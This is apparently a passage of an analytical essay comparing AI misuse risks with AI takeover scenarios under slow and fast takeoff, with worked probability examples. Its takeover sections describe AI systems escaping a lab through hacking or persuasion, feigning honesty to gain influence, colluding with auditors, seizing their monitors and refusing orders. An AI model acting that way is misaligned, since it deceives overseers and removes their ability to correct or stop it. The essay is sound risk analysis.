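The plausibility scores only rank the scenarios. A scenario scored 6 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one scored 3, and Martin warns that even Misaligned Metrics, which scored 7, may be less than 50 percent likely. For the same reason, multiplying the two columns wouldn't give a meaningful overall risk.

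Martin estimates that a takeover by many influence-seeking AI systems, like the one in the survey, would score about 4 for plausibility. Five of the thirteen misuse scenarios score higher, two score the same and six score lower, so takeover ranks around the middle even in a world he designed to make misuse the main concern. Its severity would presumably be close to 10, because in the survey's version people die out or permanently lose all influence. On these numbers, it would be at least as bad as the 60 Second War, which has the same plausibility and a severity of 9.

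The severity scores are harder to interpret. Cascading Collapse gets a 4, although Martin thinks it very unlikely to cause extinction and compares its damage to that of a major non-nuclear war. A 4 would be far too high if severity measured only the chance of an existential catastrophe, so he seems to be counting direct damage as well. The 60 Second War gets a 9 partly because he defines it as a war with weapons that could make the Earth uninhabitable. Whether anyone would have such weapons is uncertain, but that uncertainty belongs in the plausibility score.

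Martin also rates each category as a whole. He rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity and low in plausibility, and decay as moderate to low in severity and high in plausibility. The scores for individual scenarios only loosely support these ratings. The median severity is 4 for both decay and totalitarianism, and the median plausibility is between 4 and 5 for both decay and war. Decay's high plausibility rating comes from Misaligned Metrics and Monolithic Monopoly, which are also the two mildest scenarios in the table.

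### Why war comes first

Martin looks for scenarios that score high on both scales. Only three have a plausibility of at least 4 and a severity of at least 7: the two wars and 21st Century Visigoths. He accepts that the Visigoths scenario may be as dangerous as war and says the two have a lot in common. A fairer statement of his result might be that new weapons are the biggest misuse risk, whether states or terrorists use them.

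He gives two reasons for concern about war. New technologies have often proved destructive through war, so this route to disaster is familiar. He can also name particular AI-assisted weapons that seem feasible soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a later summary of the report, gives the same reasons and calls war "perhaps the most concerning" category.

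Martin also cites an earlier report by other researchers, who used battle deaths in past wars to estimate the background risk of extinction from a major war at very roughly 1 percent. The estimate assumes that war deaths follow a power law, which makes wars many times worse than any on record rare but not negligibly rare. There have been too few large wars to test this assumption properly, and other distributions might fit the same data but imply a much lower risk of extinction.

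The historical argument shows that war is easier to study than, for example, AI propaganda, as Martin says. It is weaker evidence that war is more likely to end civilisation. Every past war has left most of humanity alive, and the wars that worry him most would be unlike any of them. We also can't use precedent to compare war with AI takeover, because AI takeover has no precedent. Martin thinks misaligned AI plausibly accounts for most of the total existential risk, so when he calls war the biggest threat, he means the biggest of the threats that remain under his premises.

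A newer and larger survey gives some support to his emphasis on weapons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts expected the most severe harm to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

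Weapons and competition would fit into Martin's war scenarios. The centralisation of power fits less easily, since he thinks totalitarianism is implausible. But Saeri and colleagues used a much lower bar for catastrophe, which included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a government could do that much damage without ruling the world forever. Their survey also doesn't show whether misuse is worse than takeover. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the highest figure among the leading risks, but that category includes criminals, misaligned AI and accidents.

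### How the slow premise affects the ratings

Institutions take a long time to decay. In Let Them Eat Cake, automation first creates new jobs, then destroys more than it creates. Governments introduce a basic income, which keeps people alive but leaves them dependent on a small group of owners. Eventually the rich inherit nearly all their wealth, professionals fight to get their children into the few jobs left, and some of the elite start to ask why people who contribute nothing should vote. This would take at least a generation. Misaligned Metrics takes about a decade, and Freedom in Security requires an emergency to last so long that people stop thinking of it as one. If takeoff lasted six months, none of these scenarios would get past its early stages.

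A slow takeoff would also give people years to respond. Martin warns against "sleepwalk bias", the mistake of assuming that people will carry on as usual while a disaster approaches. He thinks that weak forms of Misaligned Metrics are very likely, but that the really harmful version could happen only if there were almost no coherent response from anyone. In Let Them Eat Cake, the economy has grown so much that even a little redistribution would prevent the poverty. The plausibility of 6 therefore assumes that elected governments are powerless or captured for decades, which a slow takeoff makes possible but not likely.

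Weapons also need time to spread. In 21st Century Visigoths, small groups get hold of AI models that help them attack power grids and design diseases, and persuasive AI helps them recruit the experts they lack. Governments spend far more on defence but can't develop, test and deploy protective technology quickly enough. Finally, a terrorist cell with a stolen model and ordinary laboratory equipment releases a virus that kills more than half of humanity. Martin recognises that all this has to happen before AI transforms technology in general and before an AI takeover. It also has to happen before defences catch up. He thinks the scenario may be too pessimistic about defences, since governments have much greater resources and could use AI to watch for attacks.

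States also need time to arm. Before the 60 Second War can happen, both countries have to automate their weapons research, their factories and much of their military command, all without losing control of the AI. Martin gives the example of drone swarms that go from concept to mass production in one year instead of the usual fifteen. That is very fast, so the takeoff is "slow" only in the sense that people are still in charge when the weapons are produced.

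The two governments in this scenario go to war partly because they expect a fast takeoff, in which a lead of a few months in AGI could bring absolute dominance. If takeoff is as slow as Martin assumes, they are probably wrong, because a few months' lead would give them only slightly better weapons. But they wouldn't know this in advance, and could go to war over the mistaken belief. So the scenario depends on a slow takeoff to make the weapons available, and much of the motive for war comes from a widespread fear of a fast one. Better evidence that takeoff will be slow might make this war less likely.

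For totalitarianism, assuming slow takeoff instead lowers some of the ratings. In the scenario 2084, China needs a military advantage equivalent to a century or more of technological progress, enough to win a nuclear war with confidence. Martin thinks this is unlikely because technology spreads and rivals catch up. He rates the scenario's plausibility at only 2, partly because it requires a specific takeoff speed, one fast enough to produce a large lead. In Silent Strings, a gradual spread of AI might help a totalitarian movement start in several places at once, but it would also leave many competing powers that no single movement could control.

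Martin says totalitarianism becomes more of a concern if takeoff is fast and AI is aligned, because whoever owned the AI could easily take over. His other reasons for considering it implausible are that totalitarian states are historically rare and that he found little evidence that AI could persuade whole societies to act against their own interests. But someone who expects a fast takeoff shouldn't simply adopt his verdict.

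Catalytic Conflict depends least on takeoff speed. It needs tense relations between NATO and Russia, an automated monitoring system that malfunctions, and the nuclear weapons that both sides already have. The system mistakes a Russian military exercise for a real drone launch, and NATO, with no time to check, strikes first. Russia is losing the conventional war that follows, so it uses tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides end up firing everything they have. Martin thinks such a conflict could start in Eastern Europe or Taiwan within five to ten years. Because it could start before takeoff begins, the scenario's rating would stay the same even if takeoff were expected to be longer or shorter.

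### The company with a secret superintelligence

The Authoritarian Pivotal Act fits badly into a slow takeoff. A "pivotal act" is a drastic step to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. In Martin's story, a company called AlphaBrain already dominates much of the economy when it secretly builds an aligned superintelligence. Fearing that less careful competitors are close behind, its leaders buy their way into key industries, place advisers in governments, shape public opinion, and use drones to disable the armed forces of countries that resist. The company becomes a world government and justifies permanent rule by its original purpose of preventing an AI disaster.

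Martin describes this as a relatively rapid takeover that might last only a few months, and says it could happen if someone solved alignment during a fast takeoff. Yet he rates its plausibility at 3, on a scale that is supposed to be conditional on a somewhat slow takeoff. It isn't clear what the 3 means. If it is the chance that the story happens in a slow takeoff, it looks rather high, since competitors would have AI nearly as good as AlphaBrain's and could resist. If it includes some chance that takeoff is fast, it breaks his rule that the ratings exclude the possibility that the baseline is wrong.

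His main doubts about the scenario concern the company. No leading laboratory says it wants to do this. A firm reckless enough to try would struggle to attract good researchers, solve alignment and keep the project secret, and commercial pressure tends to spread new AI systems widely. These are good reasons for scepticism in a slow takeoff, but some get weaker as takeoff gets faster. A firm could keep a secret much more easily for three months than for six years, and its system wouldn't spread commercially before it was released.

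The severity of 4 depends just as much on Martin's assumption that AlphaBrain's AI does what its owners want. He assumes too that people farsighted enough to manage all this would probably value human survival. He also calls the scenario an "immense risk factor" for AI takeover, because the leaders might be following the advice of a system that was manipulating them. An obedient AI and a manipulative one could look the same from the outside until it was too late.

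### Weapons that may arrive too late

In the last part of the report, Martin examines eight military technologies that AI could improve. He asks nine questions about each, including whether AI could do the research, whether the weapon needs new hardware, whether anyone would oppose it effectively, and whether it would be more destructive than a nuclear war. In the table below, "near" means within about five years of writing, "intermediate" means later than that but before transformative AI, and "long" means ten to thirty years, when transformative AI is in wide use.

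| Technology | Term | Main obstacle | More destructive than a nuclear war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | Near | Access to laboratory equipment and materials | Yes, potentially |
| Cyberattacks | Near | AI also helps defenders | No, unless the world is very heavily automated |
| Faster weapons research | Intermediate | Robotics and physical testing | Probably not |
| Autonomous drones | Intermediate | Robotics and military procurement | Possible but unlikely |
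| Automated strategic command | Intermediate | Reluctance to hand over control | Probably not |
| Advanced nuclear weapons | Long | Complex and hazardous manufacturing | Plausibly |
| Nanoweapons | Long | New science and precision manufacturing | Plausibly far more |
| Orbital weapons | Long | Spacecraft | Plausibly far more |

Martin puts bioweapons and cyberattacks first because they depend mainly on software and existing equipment. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same distinction in its summary, and adds that many of the most dangerous capabilities might arrive before full transformative AI. If so, they might also arrive before takeoff. People who expect AI to go from human level to superintelligence in a month could still accept that terrorists will have useful AI for several years beforehand. For these weapons, the important period starts when AI first becomes good enough to help,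 which may be long before takeoff.

The order could also change if robots improve faster than Martin expected. He assumes that cost, regulation and technical problems will hold robotics back for some time. Without those delays, armies could mass-produce autonomous drones much sooner, and automated factories would speed up weapons research of every kind. Bioweapons and cyberattacks would then stand out less from the other risks.

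Bioweapons are the only technology in the table that is both near and potentially worse than nuclear war. The 60 Second War scenario requires states to have weapons of that kind, but states have limited interest in a disease they can't aim, because it has little military use and could kill their own people. Martin says the most contentious part of the story is the idea that both sides would build and use such senseless weapons. His best reply is that the Soviet Union ran a large bioweapons programme for years, although its military value was doubtful.

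Governments might find advanced nuclear weapons more attractive. Existing nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, and arms control works largely by restricting access to these materials. A pure fusion weapon wouldn't need them, so a factory could make it like any other weapon. But Martin expects that designing and building one would require automated laboratories and factories far more advanced than today's, along with a general acceleration of technology. Nanoweapons would need all of that and highly creative new science.

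AI that can do creative science and run complicated factories without people is close to the kind of AI that could take over. Martin doubts that AI tools could greatly speed up fundamental breakthroughs without reaching a point where, by his gut feeling, "misalignment becomes the predominant concern". He sees no outright contradiction, since people might have very capable AI and keep it under control. But most of the weapons that could make a war worse than a nuclear one would appear in the period when his two premises are least likely to hold.

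## How AI takeover scenarios differ with speed

An AI takeover can still happen in a slow takeoff, though Martin's misuse study sets that possibility aside by assumption. The slower speed mainly changes how AI systems get power. In the fast scenarios, an AI system starts with almost nothing and has to seize power before anyone reacts. In the slow ones, people spend years putting AI systems in charge of companies, police forces and armies, and find out too late that they can't take control back.

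In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) sorted seven well-known AI takeover stories. They count an outcome as a takeover if AI systems with goals that are bad by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. By this definition, a takeover needn't involve violence, or even a moment when anyone notices it.

AI takeover scenarios can be sorted mainly by three variables. The first is speed, or whether AI abilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one AI system takes over or many do. The third is what goals the systems have and how they acquired them. In "outer misalignment", developers train an AI towards the wrong target and the AI learns to pursue that target, as when a policing system trained to reduce reported crime learns to discourage people from reporting crimes. In "inner misalignment",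 the AI acquires an unrelated goal that happened to produce good scores in training.

| | One AI system takes over | Many AI systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Brain in a box (an outer-misaligned and an inner-misaligned version) | Flash economy |
| Slow | Soft takeoff leading to a decisive strategic advantage | *What failure looks like*, parts 1 and 2; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web |

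"Fast" here means a sudden jump rather than a short takeoff, though the jump in the fast stories takes several months at most. All seven stories involve AI that is good at many things and can carry out long plans, so the table leaves out takeovers by narrower systems.

### The fast scenarios

In "brain in a box", the story most people remember from Bostrom's book, a laboratory trains a capable AI system in a world much like today's, and the system very quickly becomes superintelligent. Its goals are wrong, but its makers have had no chance to discover this. It then has to get out of the laboratory. Its makers might release it to make money, it might talk an employee into releasing it, or it might break out during testing.

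An AI that has just escaped has no money, factories or soldiers, so it needs at least one ability good enough to make up for that. The most likely ones are hacking and persuasion, because both would let it take over things people have already built. It might steal money, rent computers to run copies of itself, and hire people who think they are working for an ordinary company. It then has to complete the takeover before any government understands what is happening.

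In this story, the AI can take over after very few human mistakes. Somebody has to build the system, and somebody may have to let it out. In a follow-up comparison of the seven stories, Martin points out that commercial pressure hardly matters after that, since nobody gets to decide whether to keep using the system. It also doesn't matter whether engineers could have corrected its faults by trial and error, because they have no time to try.

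The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that an AI could take over the world from such a weak start. Martin finds that two analogies lead to opposite conclusions. If military power follows economic power, the AI would need a substantial share of the world's resources before attempting a takeover. But a few people have come to rule large parts of the world, which suggests that an AI might not have to be much cleverer than a smart human. I think the second analogy is weaker than it looks, because most conquerors began with an army or a country.

 

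A fast takeover could also involve many systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a company that invents a digital currency and releases free software for automated bargaining to encourage use of the currency. Developers use the software to set up organisations that run themselves. There are five of these by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have business deals with almost every major company, partly because some run anonymous news sites that leak damaging facts at useful moments. In the second half of the year, one of the organisations starts building free houses.

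Governments are slow to act because these developments, unlike a pandemic, look like good news. Early in the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. If every factory kept building, one would become more than a million in about eight days. By the time people realise what is happening, the factories are too well defended to stop. People eventually die because the machines use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

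### Slow takeoff, gradual takeover

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two stories in which AI spreads widely before anything goes badly wrong. The first begins with trial and error, which works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. AI makes the first kind of task much easier but helps less with the second.

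Institutions therefore keep getting better at hitting their measured targets. A police force run this way reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding its failures and intimidating those who complain. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. When investors try to use their profits to change the world, the advisers around them persuade them that they have succeeded.

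For a while, people notice these problems and choose better targets. Eventually the whole system becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they use AI for that too, and the correcting AI also pursues something measurable. Some countries slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people argue about whether things are going well, and their uncertainty is reasonable because people are in fact getting richer. Human values end up as one of many influences on the future, and not an especially strong one.

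In this scenario, nobody can say which day people lost control. The AI systems don't need to be able to defeat people, because people keep delegating to them. Clarke and Martin think there is perhaps an even chance that the systems would leave some humans alone, because their targets capture enough of what people want that killing everybody would count as a bad result.

Critch's slower story, the Production Web, has cruder targets and a worse ending. Technology companies sell software that is meant to help managers but turns out to be able to replace them. Companies that use it pull ahead of those that don't and start to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, electricity and robotic manufacturing, until they no longer need anything from outside the group. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous payoffs.

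These companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to sue them or win an antitrust case against them. Their own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only placating it. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and could stop them only through something like a civil war. The scenario ends the same way as the flash economy, but several years later.

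Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate and keep up. The outcome is the same each time, because competition to produce more rewards whoever takes the next step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. If he is right, making one company's AI safe wouldn't help much.

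When Critch published the story, readers pointed out a weak point: if each company's AI did what its directors wanted, it could warn them where things were heading. Critch answers that the directors would already have told the AI to consult them less often, because their competitors had done the same and the meetings were slowing the company down. This is believable for ordinary business decisions, but less believable when the oxygen is running out, unless the systems had already stopped obeying, in which case the story is partly about misaligned AI after all.

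### Slow takeoff, sudden takeover

A ten-year takeoff can also end in a one-day takeover. In Christiano's second story, developers train huge numbers of AI systems and keep those that perform well. Some of these systems seek influence for its own sake, and they perform well because good work is the best way to be given more of it. If developers then favour systems that seem honest and helpful, the influence-seeking systems have a reason to seem that way.

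Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while few would match the intended goal. But training changes systems a little at a time, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

If power-seeking AI systems exist, they spend years making themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails spectacularly, for instance when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually the world depends so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. At that point, the systems have more to gain from having power after the existing order collapses than from keeping it going.

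Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption pushes other systems into situations they weren't trained for, and frightened people make things worse. Unlike in an ordinary disaster, the influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards, and people can't get rid of them. He also describes a bloodless version in which a general gives an order and nothing happens. The government panics and tries to act through other automated institutions, which don't respond either.

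This language can make the story sound milder than it is. One reader complained that it leads people to overlook the robot armies that would seize power. Kokotajlo, who by 2021 considered some version of this story the most plausible route to doom, reads "correlated automation failure" as a euphemism for a coup and suggests rereading the story with that in mind.

Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" describes AI systems that pursue measurable targets and eventually turn violent. A factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it, which makes the accounts look very good. Engineers add more monitoring and the collusion stops. After years of similar repairs, people become confident. But the systems are still trying to make the world look good to their monitors, and once they are capable enough, the easiest way to do that is to seize the monitors and remove anybody who might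 interfere.

What people could learn from a slow takeoff depends on whether the takeover would be gradual or sudden. In a gradual takeover, people can see the evidence but reasonably disagree about what it means. Before a sudden takeover, the evidence is misleading because the systems behave well for as long as good behaviour gets them more power, so ten years without trouble would be only weak evidence that no sudden takeover is coming.

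Kokotajlo proposed a different sudden ending in 2019, in which one project pulls ahead. He accepted for the sake of argument that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30 percent or more. During the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country thirty years ahead of everybody else could probably have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At the faster speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology. Secrets can also last that long. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb.

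In January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo withdrew his earlier argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, which puts it three years ahead. To dominate them, it would need to be thirty years ahead, with 3,000 secret ideas. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead is enough to dominate, as he had argued. But the rivals now discover 1,000 ideas a year, so the project still needs 3,000 secret ideas, and its 300 put it less than four months ahead.

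A project could avoid this if most of its progress came from its own discoveries, since it would then speed up as its hoard of ideas grew. But a slow takeoff usually means that many groups contribute and most ideas circulate, so leads shrink automatically. Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument supported nearly the opposite of his original claim.

He still thought that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and that such leads are fairly common. But he gave up the claim that a project had a good chance of keeping a lead for several years. He also suggested two ways a single company might still gain a decisive advantage. First, he thought it would probably be enough for the company to do about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Second, the company could capture the government through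 lobbying and activism rather than defeat it in a war, possibly after its own AI had captured the company. The second suggestion is stronger because it requires a large technological lead only over the officials in one country, not over other countries.

### Why people would hand over power

Every one of these stories needs something to happen quickly and, except for the first, something else to go on for a long time.

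| Scenario | What has to happen quickly | What has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | The system becomes unstoppable before its makers find the fault | Almost nothing |
| Flash economy | AI organisations build defended factories before governments agree on a response | About a year of public goodwill |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Institutions become complicated faster than people learn to correct them | Years of delegation while measured results look good |
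| Production Web | Automated companies outpace regulators | Years in which countries that hold back keep losing out |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Failures spread before people can disconnect the systems | Years of apparently good behaviour |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | The systems seize their monitors before anyone can stop them | Years of repairs that seem to work |
| Soft takeoff leading to a decisive strategic advantage | One project's research outpaces everybody else's | Secrecy for several years |

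Martin's explanation for the right-hand column is that the slow stories replace a technical assumption with a social one. In the fast stories, nobody responds because there is no time. The slow stories leave plenty of time, so they need a reason for the response to fail. But they can assume a much less capable AI, because a system that already runs factories and drones needs far less ability to take over than one that starts on a single company's servers.

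People may fail to respond to a fault because they don't notice it or because they tolerate it. The first is more plausible, since companies wouldn't knowingly release a system that was already trying to seize power, but they would release one that had passed their tests, and the tests might not cover the situations that matter. Martin thinks the worst case is that engineers can repair AI systems one fault at a time, but only until the systems reach a certain level of ability. If such repairs always worked, there would be no disaster, and if they never worked, there would be a series of accidents that nobody could fix, and people might stop. But if the repairs work for ten years and then fail, each success during those years gives people a reason to hand over more control.

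He suspects that current methods are heading toward this middle case, because they train AI to produce results that look good to human judges. That seems right for the stories about outer misalignment. It may also hold for inner misalignment, depending on how capable a system has to be before it can fake good behaviour, but he leaves that question open.

It is harder to explain why people would tolerate faults they can see. Martin compares AI to nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, which are both dangerous and useful. Countries have refrained from using nuclear weapons in wars since 1945, even when they might have brought a temporary advantage, but the world went on burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. AI would resemble fossil fuels if the profits came early and the damage came late and fell mainly on other people, and nuclear weapons if the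 damage was immediate and hit whoever caused it.

On this test, part 1 of *What failure looks like* is fairly plausible, since the harm is spread thinly and the benefits are real. The Production Web is less so, because people have to carry on through several years of obvious warning signs. Martin says that a scenario becomes less plausible the more decisions have to go wrong. That is true if the decisions are independent, but in Critch's story they all go wrong because of competitive pressure, and a country that gives in to it once will probably give in the next time. So the number of bad decisions matters less than whether anything would relieve the pressure, such as an agreement between the main countries.

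### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control even if AI systems had no serious faults. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them fairly healthy and somewhat content. If AI provides the revenue and does the fighting, the government no longer has that reason to look after them. Managers and ministers who keep people in charge out of principle lose to competitors who don't.

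People could try to use one part of society to protect them from another, for instance by voting for a government that taxes automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the pressures in one part spread to the others. A state that gets most of its income from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and by then AI might be producing much of what voters read. This process doesn't require a jump in AI ability or an AI that wants power, but it does take time, since a society can't become dependent on machines in all these ways in a few weeks.

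The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people like power and would use obedient AI to keep it. Shareholders don't have to make good business decisions to collect the profits. They can let an AI run the company as ruthlessly as any competitor and still decide how the profits are spent. Keeping people alive would cost little, since feeding everybody takes only around 1 percent of world output today. If AI systems do what their owners want, some humans should therefore remain in control. If they don't, the problem is ordinary misalignment rather than gradual disempowerment.

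Much depends on whether staying in control of AI slows a company down once or continually. Suppose that one company never checks what its AI is doing, while its rival's checks slow its growth by 1 percent a week. If they started equal, the careful company would have only about 7 percent of the careless one's power after five years. If it could instead spend one month making sure that its AI was trustworthy and then stop checking, it would lose only that month. Critics of the paper expect something like the one-month delay. Its defenders expect continual delays, because companies would keep replacing their AI with new versions and would have to decide each time how much delay to accept for more certainty.

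The defenders also reply that most AI will belong to companies and governments, which serve human interests less well than people assume. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry doesn't necessarily serve the citizens. One of the paper's authors accepts that the argument depends on an unsettled question: whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Two rival cities with brilliant AI diplomats, for example, might end their arms race or continue it more efficiently.

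The objection is fairly strong against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It offers most people much less comfort, because the humans who stay in power could be a handful of owners, and a critic who makes the objection says ordinary people shouldn't find it reassuring. Rule by a few owners would be closer to the scenario in Martin's Let Them Eat Cake than to an AI takeover.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption behind these accounts, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their place in society. This isn't obvious, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, which all depend on a fairly stable society. Mass unemployment or a paralysed government could halt the process halfway. A slower takeover leaves more chances for such a disruption, and anyone proposing a gradual scenario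 has to explain why none of them stops it.

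## How conditioning on takeoff speed changes a risk rating

People could misuse AI, or AI systems could take over, in either a slow or a fast takeoff, but the chance of each depends on the speed. Converting ratings that assume a slow takeoff into overall estimates takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but it can change which danger ranks first.

### From a conditional rating to an overall one

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Takeoff is slow in 80 of them, and AI takes over in 4 of those 80. The probability of takeover given a slow takeoff is then 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given":

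P(takeover | slow) = P(takeover and slow) / P(slow) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05

The answer would still be 5 percent whether AI took over in all of the 20 fast futures or in none of them.

To get the overall chance, multiply the chance of takeover at each speed by the chance of that speed, and add the results. This rule is the law of total probability:

P(takeover) = P(takeover | slow) × P(slow) + P(takeover | fast) × P(fast)

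The calculation works only if the speeds don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Strictly, it also needs a term for futures in which AI never takes off, but the example below omits that term to keep the arithmetic short.

All the figures in the example are invented. Suppose that takeover has a 5 percent chance in a slow takeoff and a 30 percent chance in a fast one, because engineers have less time to find faults. Catastrophic misuse has an 8 percent chance in a slow takeoff and a 2 percent chance in a fast one, because criminals and governments have less time to get the technology and learn to use it. Someone who studies only slow takeoffs will report that misuse is the bigger danger, and will be right about slow takeoffs. But if the chance of a slow takeoff is 80 percent, the overall figures are:

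- Takeover: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 4% + 6% = 10%
- Misuse: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.4% + 0.4% = 6.8%

Takeover is now the bigger danger, even though takeoff will probably be slow and misuse is the bigger danger if it is.

Someone would have to be more than about 90.3% sure of a slow takeoff to rank misuse above takeover. If p is the chance of a slow takeoff, the chance of takeover, in percent, is 5p + 30(1 − p), or 30 − 25p, and the chance of misuse is 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p. Misuse is more likely when 2 + 6p > 30 − 25p, which gives p > 28/31, or about 0.903.

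| Chance of a slow takeoff | Takeover overall | Misuse overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| 95% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The threshold is so high because misuse is only 3 points more likely than takeover in a slow takeoff, while takeover is 28 points more likely than misuse in a fast one. A slow takeoff therefore has to be more than nine times as likely as a fast one for misuse to be the greater overall risk. The threshold falls to about 81 percent if the chance of takeover in a fast takeoff is 15 percent instead of 30, and rises to about 97 percent if the chance of takeover in a slow takeoff is 7 percent instead of 5.

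Few people who have thought about takeoff are 90 percent sure that it will be slow. Christiano wasn't, even when he argued for the gradual view, and he has since become more worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### Misreading a conditional rating

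People often repeat a conditional risk rating without its condition, which makes it sound like an overall rating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes one of the most pessimistic positions in the field, but that position is conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. A reader could accept this and still think extinction unlikely, perhaps because she expects governments to stop the project. If she sees a 20 percent chance that anybody builds such a system, and a 90 percent chance of extinction if somebody does, this route contributes 18 percentage points to her overall estimate.

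The drawback of overall figures is that they don't show how the risk depends on takeoff speed. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, a risk of more than 50 percent. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. None of these quoted figures specifies a takeoff speed. An overall estimate of 10 percent might combine 5 percent for slow takeoffs with 30 percent for fast ones, as in the example, or it might be 10 percent at every speed. Two people could therefore agree on the total but disagree about whether the speed matters.

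Another mistake is to compare the misuse figure from a study of slow takeoffs with the takeover figure from a study of fast ones, which in the example would mean comparing 8 percent with 30 percent. The two figures are for different takeoff speeds, so they can't both apply to the same future.

People also confuse the chance that a catastrophe had a particular cause with the chance of the catastrophe. In his essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asks readers to suppose that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and to work out why. His guess is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up and nobody can point to a single cause. He is guessing what a disaster would look like, not how likely it is, and he also thinks a golden age is quite possible. The expert survey behind Martin's categories likewise asked researchers to suppose that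 a catastrophe had already happened.

The invented example shows how far apart such figures can be. The overall chance of a misuse catastrophe is 6.8 percent, and the chance given a slow takeoff is 8 percent. If no future contains both a takeover and a misuse catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe is 16.8 percent, so the chance that misuse was the cause, given a catastrophe, is about 40 percent. A headline could use any of these three misuse figures. Fast takeoffs account for 60 percent of the takeovers, although they make up only 20 percent of the futures.

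Martin's plausibility scores only rank his scenarios, so multiplying them by severity can make the wrong scenario look most dangerous. The 60 Second War scores 36 and Catalytic Conflict 35. But if their plausibility scores of 4 and 5 stood for probabilities of 2 and 10 percent, and their severity scores of 9 and 7 for 90 and 70 percent, the risks would be 1.8 and 7 percent, making Catalytic Conflict nearly four times as dangerous. For the same reason, a plausibility of 4 can't be used in the law of total probability until someone decides what probability it stands for.

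Finally, a rating may depend on a second premise that readers forget after accounting for the first. Martin's ratings assume both a slow takeoff and that misaligned AI doesn't overshadow misuse. Suppose the 8 percent chance of catastrophic misuse in the example assumed both premises, and alignment succeeds in 70 percent of slow takeoffs. In the other 30 percent, suppose the chance of catastrophic misuse is 4 percent, because AI that doesn't obey criminals is less useful to them. The chance of misuse given a slow takeoff is then 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 4%, or 6.8 percent. This narrows misuse's lead over takeover in slow takeoffs and raises the threshold for ranking misuse first from 90 to 94 percent.

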